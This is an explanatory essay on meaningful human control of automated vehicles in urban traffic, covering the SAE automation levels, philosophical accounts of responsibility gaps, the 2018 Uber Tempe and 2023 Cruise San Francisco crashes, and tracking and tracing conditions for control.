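# Human control of automated vehicles in urban traffic: philosophical and engineering principles

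## What does it mean to control an automated vehicle in a city?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Some of these vehicles still have a driver, who must watch the software and correct it. Others carry passengers through city streets with nobody at the wheel. Anyone in the front seat is only one of many people who influence what the car does. Engineers wrote the software, a company sent the car out, a legislature set the speed limit, and a pedestrian who steps off the kerb makes it brake. It matters which of these people controls the car because people are usually held responsible for what they control. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when the use of software leaves nobody who can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

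The idea of control is hardest to apply in cities, because automated vehicles there drive in mixed traffic, alongside ordinary cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

### Levels of driving automation

Engineers and regulators usually sort automated vehicles by a six-level scale from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE is an association of engineers that writes voluntary standards for the car and aerospace industries. It first issued the scale in 2014, and the April 2021 edition is still current.

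Automated vehicles are classified mainly by who watches the road and who takes over when the software fails or reaches its limits. SAE calls the second role the fallback.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and software share the work | Driver | Driver |
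| 2 | Partial driving automation | Software | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Software | Software | A person, on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Software | Software | Software |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Software | Software | Software |

A car with automatic emergency braking is still at Level 0 because the system acts only briefly. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, is Level 1. At Level 2, partial automation, the software steers and sets the speed but recognises only some of what happens on the road. The person in the seat is a supervising driver, who must respond to anything the software does not recognise.

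Level 3 is the first level at which the software also watches the road and counts as an automated driving system. The person may look away, but she must stay receptive to a request to take over, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after making one. At Level 4 the system needs no human fallback, so everyone on board is a passenger and may sleep. A driverless taxi that keeps to a fixed service area is Level 4. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive, and covers any road that a typically skilled human could reasonably drive.

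The scale is a limited guide to control. Manufacturers assign a level according to what they intend a feature to do, and SAE International states that no set of tests could establish it. The level describes the role that the design assigns to a person, not whether that person performs it or could. Someone who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car is still its fallback by definition. The levels are also not a ranking. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks reached Level 4 decades ago, although a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder task.

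The shuttle and the city car differ in their operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which engineers designed the system to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Choosing the domain is one way for people to control a car they will never sit in. *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper by Calvert, Johnsen and George on keeping humans in control, describes a model whose sensors work poorly in low light. Driving it at dusk would conflict with the aim of not harming people, so the designers include "sufficient daylight" in the domain, and a legislature can support them by prohibiting use outside it. Not every limit is set for safety, because companies may also choose the domain to suit their revenue, as SAE notes.

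A vehicle that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. At SAE Levels 1 and 2, the driver has to bring it there. At Level 3, the person who took over does so if she judges it necessary, and at Levels 4 and 5 the system must do so itself. SAE leaves open whether the car stops in its lane, pulls out of traffic, or drives itself back to the depot. On a narrow street, the choice matters a good deal to other road users, because a car stopped safely in its lane may still block an ambulance.

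### The layers of a city trip

In 1985, the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three layers, and J3016 borrows his scheme.

The strategic layer is trip planning: whether to go, when, and by which route. The tactical layer is manoeuvring in traffic, such as passing a van that is unloading in the lane, choosing a speed outside a school, or deciding whether to let a cyclist in. The operational layer consists of split-second actions, such as making small corrections to stay in the lane or braking suddenly when a ball rolls out. Under SAE's definition, automated driving covers the tactical and operational layers, while the user plans the trip.

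The driver of an ordinary car chooses the destination and route, decides how to respond to other traffic, and controls the steering and speed. With partial automation, the car handles routine steering and speed, while the driver watches for other road users, such as vans and cyclists, and decides how to respond to them. In a driverless taxi, the passenger chooses the destination and when to travel. The company's software may well choose the route, and it does all the driving. The passenger still decides where the car goes, which matters, but has no say in how much room it gives a cyclist.

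### City streets and motorways

On a motorway, the surrounding traffic is all motor vehicles going the same way, and they join or leave at known places. A city street also has pedestrians, cyclists, scooters, buses and delivery vans. Many of the people on it are vulnerable road users, who have no vehicle body to protect them and move more freely than cars do. A pedestrian can stop halfway across the road, turn back, or appear from between two parked cars.

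Much of the interaction between road users in a city is negotiation. Someone who wants to cross away from a marked crossing checks whether the approaching car is slowing and looks for the driver's face, and the driver nods or lifts a hand. Without a driver, no one gives that signal, and the software has to infer the pedestrian's intentions from posture and movement. Cars from different makers and at different levels of automation also behave differently, and the pedestrian may not know which kind is approaching.

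People in cities often break traffic rules for good reason, as when a driver crosses a solid line to get round a van that is unloading. A car that never crossed the line would wait behind the van until it left. Some rule-breaking is less innocent. For example, a person who has learned that automated cars always brake can step out in front of one on purpose.

Motorway driving is also difficult, because mistakes at high speed do more harm and stopping in lane, tolerable on a side street, is dangerous among fast traffic. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was already serving city streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area when it opened their freeways to some riders in November 2025, as the news agency Xinhua reported in *Waymo begins offering robotaxi rides on freeways in some U.S. cities* (2025). In mid-2026 it halted freeway service for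 more than two months, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The claim that cities are harder is therefore best read as meaning that it is harder to understand and coordinate with people there.

### Three senses of control

SAE International strongly discourages using the word "control" without a qualifier, because lawyers, engineers and ordinary speakers mean different things by it. Saying that a driver "does not have control" may also wrongly suggest that humans have lost all authority over the car. The word is too useful to give up, but it has at least three meanings that need to be distinguished.

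One is operating the vehicle: steering, braking and accelerating it.

Another form of control is the ability to intervene. A supervising driver has this if she can notice trouble in time and reach the wheel. Engineers use the term operational control both for people who can intervene at once and for people who are already steering. There are also slower and weaker forms of intervention. A passenger may request that a Level 4 car stop or hand over the driving, though the system may delay the handover until it determines that it is safe. In remote assistance, a worker in a control room can give the car advice or permission while its software keeps driving.

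In the remaining sense, someone controls a vehicle when its behaviour responds to their reasons. For example, a city council that wants children to be safe lowers the speed limit outside a school, and cars slow down there. No councillor drives the cars or could stop one that ignored the limit. But the cars slow down because the council wants children to be safe, and if it changes the limit, their speed should change too.

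It is easy to have control in one of these senses and lack it in another. A supervising driver absorbed in her phone can in principle intervene, even while the car does something she would never have chosen. The council cannot intervene, even when the car does what the council wants.

The third sense of control grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Calvert and colleagues recount that in 2015 scientists, entrepreneurs and policymakers called for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Researchers later applied the phrase to other machines, including cars, and gave it two conditions. Tracking requires that the system follow human reasons, and tracing requires that some person understand the system and answer for it.

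### The people who might be in control

With three senses in play, the list of candidates grows long. Roughly in order of their distance from any single movement of the car, it runs:

- Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who can make the car brake, wait or give way.
- The person in the driving seat, where there is one, who drives, supervises or stands by as the fallback.
- The passenger, who sets the destination and may be able to demand a stop.
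- Police officers and firefighters, who redirect traffic at the scene of a crash.
- Remote staff, who advise the car or, in some designs, steer it from a distance.
- The company that runs the fleet, which decides where and when its cars go out and keeps them in repair.
- The road authority, which paints the markings and times the signals. Calvert and colleagues imagine its traffic-management centre giving a blocked car permission to cross a solid line.
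- Designers and programmers, who settle how cautious the car is and what it does when it is unsure.
- Regulators and legislators, who write the rules of the road and the terms on which such cars may use it, and behind them the public that elects and presses them.

Under J3016, a pedestrian who signals her presence to the car is not a remote driver, and neither is a motorist who flashes his headlamps or a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that a stop sign no longer applies. The standard treats them as only creating conditions that the system senses. This is right about operating the vehicle, but it is less clear for the third sense of control. A pedestrian and a fallen branch can both make a car brake, but only the pedestrian has reasons for being in the road.

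### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo publishes more than most operators about where its cars run, and California's regulator publishes figures on how much they drive in that state. In July 2026 Quartz (2026) listed eleven areas with public service: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and San Francisco. In September, Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) put the company's count at 14 cities. By 21 October Waymo also had riders in a 24-square-mile area of Las Vegas, and a week later it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five of its existing areas. Waymo reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, they were in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes over that distance than human drivers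 would have been.

Waymo says little about fleet sizes. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and only dozens in newer cities such as Denver. These estimates are rough and second-hand. All these numbers also cover only Waymo in the United States, and leave out Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets.

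The California figures are more reliable because Waymo must report them to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard gives 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, which is about 50 per cent more than a year earlier. In the third quarter, the cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, and remote staff helped them about four times per hundred rides. The cars had no rider aboard for 47.9 per cent of those miles, so no passenger could have asked them to stop.

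## Who is responsible when the software was driving?

When a car hurts someone, people usually look first at the driver. The driver chose the speed and had a duty to watch the road, so it makes sense to ask whether she did something wrong. If software was driving, nobody in the car made those choices. The engineers who wrote the software influenced what happened, but perhaps months earlier and without any particular street in mind.

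Some philosophers conclude that certain crashes will create a responsibility gap. Others think the worry is old, exaggerated, or badly put. The answer depends largely on what "responsible" means and on what happened in actual crashes.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument concerns machines that learn, and it has four steps:

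1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between different actions.
2. The people who make or operate a machine are therefore responsible for what it does only as far as they can predict and influence its behaviour.
3. Machines that learn from experience reduce people's ability to do either.
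4. Such machines will therefore sometimes cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

The first step is a common view in moral philosophy. Matthias explains the second with the example of a candle. A man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible, because he knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could expect that. An operating manual similarly passes control from the maker to the user, because she can learn from it what the machine will do.

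The argument depends mostly on the third step. A programmer writes every line of a conventional program and can find the faulty one. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so engineers have to test it from outside. Some systems also keep learning in service, so they change after the tests and have to make mistakes to improve. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will be short on average, but it could not have predicted this wait. A human supervisor cannot always help either, since the machine may be too fast for her or use information she lacks.

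Society could refuse to use machines like these, but Matthias does not think that is realistic. He also accepts that some losses are already nobody's fault. If a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole while a technician on Earth is steering it through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is to blame and everyone shares the loss. He fears that such cases will become much more common.

The argument is weaker for city cars than it first appears. A company may be unable to predict a particular crash but still know that some crashes will happen. Matthias rejects this reply because a statistic about lifts guarantees nothing about any one lift. That is true, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out, as a driver is when she overtakes on a blind bend. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns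 without a proper warning.

### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be lacking in a different way.

Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing. A culpability gap opens when a crash was avoidable but everyone involved has a good excuse. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist beside some roadworks. The camera supplier met its specification, the software company tested the car at other roadworks, and the road crew placed the cones as instructed. None of them could have foreseen the crash, although together they could have prevented it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and large organisations had it long before they used learning software. Learning software makes the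 problem worse by adding participants and making their combined effect harder to predict. If people can regularly escape blame this way, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

Moral accountability is the ordinary duty to explain oneself to other people, which need not involve blame. If a car lurches towards a woman on a zebra crossing and stops just short of her, she may not want anyone punished, but she will probably want to know why. A human driver could tell her that the sun was in his eyes. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no idea. The engineers may not know either, or they may know but be unwilling to tell her, because companies guard their software from competitors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss both cases, as well as engineers' difficulty in explaining to one another what their work is for.

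Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain their conduct to a public body that can question them and impose consequences. If a fire engine swerves round a stalled driverless car and narrowly misses a cyclist, for example, residents might ask the road authority why it allowed the cars on that street. If the authority relied on confidential company data that its staff could not assess, it cannot properly answer them. The important decisions have then moved from officials to private engineers, whose work the public cannot easily examine.

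Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote goals that society shares. A gap in active responsibility arises when people do not recognise this duty or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. For example, a test car might brake late for a pedestrian every few days. The person in the driving seat logs each near miss and the engineers file it as data for the next release, but nobody thinks it is their job to stop the tests. This is already a gap, even though no one has been hurt and so there is nobody to blame yet.

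Because the gaps have different causes, a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. A no-fault insurance scheme could pay the cyclist at the roadworks without anyone finding out what went wrong. If engineers can interpret the software, they might be able to explain the lurch at the crossing, though often only afterwards and to a few experts. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think interpretable software is not always necessary. A manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour can be culpable for that decision, however opaque the software is.

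### Misplaced blame

When someone suffers a serious harm, many people want a wrongdoer to receive the punishment he deserves. If an automated vehicle caused the harm, there may be nobody who deserves it, because a machine cannot deserve punishment and its makers may not have done anything bad enough. The philosopher John Danaher wrote in 2016 of a retribution gap, the mismatch between people's desire for punishment and who is in fact blameworthy. It differs from the culpability gap, which concerns only who is blameworthy. The retribution gap matters even to those who think retribution is a poor reason for punishing anyone, because frustrated people may look for a scapegoat, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note, citing Danaher.

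People may direct some of their anger at the machine. Most people would agree that it makes no sense to be angry with a car for breaking down. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) examines whether the same is true of artificial intelligence, which can behave much more like an agent.

Whoever was closest to the machine is a more convenient target for blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a person who had only limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

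A supervising driver is easy to blame after a crash because she was there, her job was to step in, and a camera may have filmed her. People may do this job badly, because it is hard to keep watching a machine that rarely fails. She may still deserve some of the blame, but she risks receiving all of it, including the share that belongs to the people who designed her job.

Scapegoating and impunity can both arise when managers have the technical means to prevent a crash but little motivation to do so, while the driver has the motivation but not the skill. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore favour the tracing condition, which would bring understanding and responsibility together in one person.

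### Doubts about the gap

One sceptical reply is that a few deaths without a culprit may be acceptable if automated cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject the simple version of this reply because it neglects individual rights and the fair distribution of risk. A city could have fewer deaths overall but more among pedestrians, who never chose to have the cars on their streets.

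Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, writing about military robots in 2016, offered a version that takes account of both. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. Simpson and Müller would accept robots on similar terms, provided that the robots reduce the total risk and keep the risk to each person as low as is technically feasible. Some accidents would still have no culprit, but that would not be a moral problem.

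Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, which is whether anyone can establish a standard of reasonable care, like the one engineers have for bridges, for software whose behaviour is hard to predict and depends on many companies. They also object to "technically feasible" as the threshold, because engineers would then tend to set the standard by which others judge them. Engineers might sincerely believe they had done everything one could expect of them, while a well-informed member of the public disagreed. Courts faced a similar difficulty in medical negligence cases, and have tended to move away from relying only on what doctors consider acceptable.

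The two sides are closer than they sound, since Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. Their objections show that someone has to work out a standard of care and that the public should have a say in it, but not that a crash would still be a moral scandal if the company had met that standard. However, the standard would not by itself give the victim an explanation or make engineers look for dangers it does not cover.

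Daniel Tigard went further in a 2020 article, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He argued that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can stretch to include new technology. This is plausible for correcting behaviour, because engineers can correct a car's behaviour after a crash, much as criticism might correct a careless driver's. It is less plausible for the practice's other functions, because a car cannot owe an injured cyclist an apology, and its maker still has to decide whether to offer one.

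Other critics want those who worry about responsibility gaps to be more precise. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* is more optimistic about the technology and challenges pessimists to defend their view. *Responsibility assignment won’t solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) doubts that "responsibility" is a good tool for analysing these cases, because the word obscures how complicated they are. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The demand for precision is fair, because "nobody is responsible" can mean that investigators cannot find out who was at fault, that nobody was at fault, or that the person with the duty never had the control she needed. These problems call for different remedies,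 and real crashes often involve more than one.

### Tempe, 2018: a test car with a supervising driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. One Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The most detailed official account is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, but does not assign legal fault.

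The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
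| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

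The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so they had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, without alerting the person in the driver's seat. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible. The car sounded an alarm, began a plan to slow down gently, and hit her at 39 miles per hour.

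The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved her, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The supervising driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and for most of the last six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the supervising driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to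 cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2020 they charged the supervising driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci wrote in 2021 that the legal process had considered her negligent and liable for the death, but she was still awaiting trial at the time.

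There was no culpability gap in the strict sense. The driver broke a rule she knew, and the company had plenty of warning. In less than a year before the crash, Uber had caught 18 operators using phones against its rules. It still rarely checked the cabin videos, and in the autumn of 2017 it removed the second employee who used to ride in each car. Uber had also trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators routinely met real ones, so it would be hard for the company to claim that a jaywalker was unforeseeable.

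Matthias's argument hardly applies to this crash, because the worst decisions were ordinary design choices. People chose the one-second wait, the limit on braking and the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. Uber changed all three after the crash. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

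The supervising driver received a disproportionate share of the blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber also deserves blame for testing unsafe features on public roads, and that the Arizona authorities deserve some for allowing the tests in order to attract technology companies. The driver was therefore a moral crumple zone, but only partly, because she could have looked up.

There was almost no moral accountability gap, because the car's records let investigators reconstruct what happened to within a fraction of a second, and Uber could explain why it had programmed the wait. The records were also more reliable than memory or testimony. The driver told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

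There was a public accountability gap because Arizona had no process for reviewing the safety of a company's plans before testing began on the state's roads. Officials therefore could not have given the public a good reason to trust Uber's plans. The state still had no such process when the NTSB published its findings 20 months later, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary.

The active responsibility gap was the most serious, and it existed before the crash. Uber's automated-vehicle division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing. The head of operations was responsible for safety along with his other duties. Many people could have noticed that a bored employee was the last protection against software that made no allowance for jaywalkers, but that was nobody's main job.

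### San Francisco, 2023: a car with no driver

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a road in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The driver fled. The taxi, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

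Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which would have been reasonable after a minor scrape. But an engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of where the woman was.

Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported that staff had tried to play the whole recording but had trouble with their internet connection, and that they did not mention the dragging aloud. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, judging the cars unsafe and accusing the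 company of misrepresenting safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay federal regulators a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

There is no culpability gap for the first collision, since the human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The dragging comes much closer to one, because there was no supervising driver to blame and it is hard to pick out an engineer who behaved badly. Anyone who worked on the pull-over manoeuvre could plausibly say she never imagined this sequence of events. Cruise as a company has a weaker excuse, because it is foreseeable that a person hit by a car may end up beneath it, and a careful human driver would check before moving again. As in other cases of the problem of many hands, the company can therefore be at fault even if no single employee is.

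The moral accountability gap arose because Cruise did not give people outside the company a full explanation. Opaque software had little to do with it, since Cruise had the video and knew within hours that its car had dragged the woman.

The same silence created a public accountability gap for about three weeks. The state had licensed the cars but relied on Cruise to tell it what they had done, so its officials could not properly answer for their decision to allow them. Unlike Arizona before the Tempe crash, California had a permit it could suspend. It closed much of the gap by suspending the permit and stating its reasons.

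Active responsibility failed at Cruise too. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an adversarial attitude to regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of Cruise's obligation to be open with the government and the public. It did not find that the company's leaders had intended to deceive regulators.

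## What makes human control meaningful?

The Tempe car and the driverless San Francisco taxi each did something that no one involved would have chosen. The Tempe car had a person in the driving seat, so a human at the wheel does not guarantee control. Advocates of "meaningful" human control of autonomous weapons had already reached a similar conclusion, but they had no detailed account of what "meaningful" added, so engineers and lawmakers did not know how to act on it.

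Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave an influential account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, intended to cover cars as well as weapons. They point out that a person can be present, and even busy, without being in control. She may have too little information or too few options, like an operator whose only job is to press a button when a light comes on. She may also misjudge what the machine can do, or have too little time to react. It would be unfair to hold her responsible in these cases, so they looked to the philosophy of responsibility for the conditions of meaningful control.

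### Guidance control

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as genes, upbringing and the state of the brain. Compatibilists think they can. Their view suits the problem of responsibility for machines, because if responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causes, people might lose responsibility whenever they handed a decision to a machine without that power.

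John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out one of the best-known compatibilist theories in 1998. They hold that a person is responsible for an action only if she has guidance control over it. This depends on the mechanism behind the action, which means the process in her mind that led to it. The mechanism must meet two conditions:

- It responds to reasons. In many situations it would lead her to recognise the reasons that matter, and in at least some it would lead her to act on them.
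- It is her own. She has taken responsibility for it, because she sees, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that other people may judge her for them.

Someone with agoraphobia may see from her window that a person in the street needs help. She knows she ought to go out, but the phobia stops her. Her decision-making mechanism does not respond to the reason to help, so she is not responsible for staying inside. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons perfectly well, but she has an excuse because somebody else put the mechanism there. By contrast, a man who decides an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because he knew it was random when he chose to rely on it.

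### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on what goes on inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people also decide and act through machines and organisations. If a car's software is part of the mechanism through which people act on the street, it makes sense to ask whether the whole arrangement responds to reasons and whether anyone can call it their own. The arrangement includes the car, its designers and users, the road signs and the traffic laws.

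Under the tracking condition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and machinery separate people from the effects. It must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons. Uber's engineers presumably wanted their car to spare pedestrians, but the software never recognised the woman with the bicycle as a pedestrian, so it could not act on their reason. No system responds correctly every time, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

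Tracing is their version of ownership. At least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system must meet both of these requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of those effects and her role.

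The term "tracing" comes from cases in which someone is responsible now because of what she did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink when she knew she would be driving. If a stranger had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility for the crash would trace back to him.

With complex machines, responsibility can trace back through many people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. She has a duty to check beforehand that the system will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. But she cannot inspect everything herself, and if an engineer or mechanic failed her, the responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

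The same person has to meet both requirements of tracing. Suppose a car's engineers know that its software is bad at recognising stationary vehicles, but consider any crash the driver's responsibility. The driver accepts that she is responsible, but thinks the car recognises everything. Nobody here satisfies tracing, because the engineers have only the knowledge and the driver has only the sense of responsibility. Tracing can help people work out who is to blame after a crash, but it is also meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the crash. The previous section called this active responsibility.

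A system can meet both conditions and still be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why she is culpable. Similarly, a taxi company could have full control of cars it had programmed to crowd cyclists off the road.

### The proximity scale

Tracking concerns the "relevant" reasons of the "relevant" people, so engineers need a way to list the candidates. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed a scale that orders reasons from proximal to distal, according to how closely they influence a particular act of the vehicle. Veluwenkamp (2022) finds the scale useful but notes that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not define it exactly. They observe that proximal reasons are usually closer to the act in time, and also simpler.

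The proximity scale extends Michon's three layers of driving. An intention to brake belongs to his operational layer and is highly proximal, while a plan to drive home belongs to his strategic layer and is more distal. Michon's layers mostly describe one driver's tasks, but the scale extends beyond the driver's plans to the aims of designers, the laws that legislators pass and the values of a whole society.

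A single action may have several true explanations, one inside another. A driver steers right because she intends to leave the motorway, but also because she wants to go home and get a good night's sleep before work. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this the accordion effect. Laws and norms extend the explanation beyond the driver. If she slows down on the slip road, part of the explanation may be that legislators wanted fewer people to die there.

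Suppose a nurse takes a driverless taxi home after a late shift:

| What the taxi does | Whose reason explains it | How proximal it is |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to her street | The nurse wants to get home and sleep | Distal, because it covers the whole trip |
| Takes the ring road | The nurse wants a quick trip, and the company wants its taxi free again soon | Intermediate, because it covers part of the trip |
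| Yields at a crossing | A pedestrian wants to cross | Proximal, because it concerns this moment |
| Brakes gently | Engineers wanted passengers to be comfortable | As simple as a proximal reason, but formed months earlier |

Several of these reasons have more distal reasons behind them. The council may have closed the city centre to through traffic, which would also explain the ring road. Legislators gave the pedestrian priority because they wanted people to cross safely. The nurse's plan explains why the taxi is at the crossing but not why it stops there, and the most proximal reason for stopping belongs to someone outside the car.

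The gentle braking is harder to place on the scale, because nobody intends this particular use of the brakes. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow for delays, since they place reasons by their order relative to one another. If someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, her intention to avoid a crater is still proximal, even though the vehicle responds many minutes later. But the engineers' decision applies to every stop the taxi will make, so it is more like a company policy than a driver's intention. On a driverless ride, there may often be nobody whose intentions belong at the most proximal end of the scale.

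The scale also gives designers a way to handle conflicts between reasons. As an example, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple rule that the car follows a proximal reason unless it conflicts with a more distal one. They imagine a woman driving manually through dense fog towards a wrecked car that she cannot see. Her car swerves round the wreck because her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. This rule favours safety and the law over the occupant's freedom, and a different society might prefer another rule. The rule is also too simple to rank all the road users at a busy crossing.

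### Driverless cars and attentive drivers

If this theory is right, people can control a car without driving it. The nurse's taxi can be under meaningful human control with nobody in the driver's seat if it reliably stops for pedestrians because legislators and engineers wanted it to, and if a manager at the company understands what the taxi can and cannot do and accepts that she will have to answer for it.

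The people responsible for the street can also help keep automated vehicles under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that cannot safely interact with cyclists might remain under control if it had a separate lane away from them. The whole system would then respond better to cyclists' interest in staying safe, even though the vehicle's own abilities would be unchanged.

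They claim only that this kind of control is possible, not that any particular car has achieved it. They thought that the autonomous weapons of their day would fail if they attacked on their own in complicated surroundings.

A driver who is paying attention may still lack meaningful control. Suppose a driver is supervising an automated car with her eyes on the road and her hands on the wheel. A lorry is blocking the lane ahead, but the software has not recognised it, and the car gives her no sign of this. She has seen the car brake for lorries many times, so she waits for it to brake again and realises too late that it will not. She could have pressed the brake at any moment, but the car was not responding to her wish to arrive alive, and she did not understand its limits.

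In a fatal crash in 2016, the software of a partially automated car similarly mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. That driver was not watching the road properly, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the car still failed to track his reasons. He wanted to leave the driving to the software, but he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car could not detect that these had come into conflict. It might have done better to slow down and stop once he ignored its warnings. They conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control.

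### Luck and agreement

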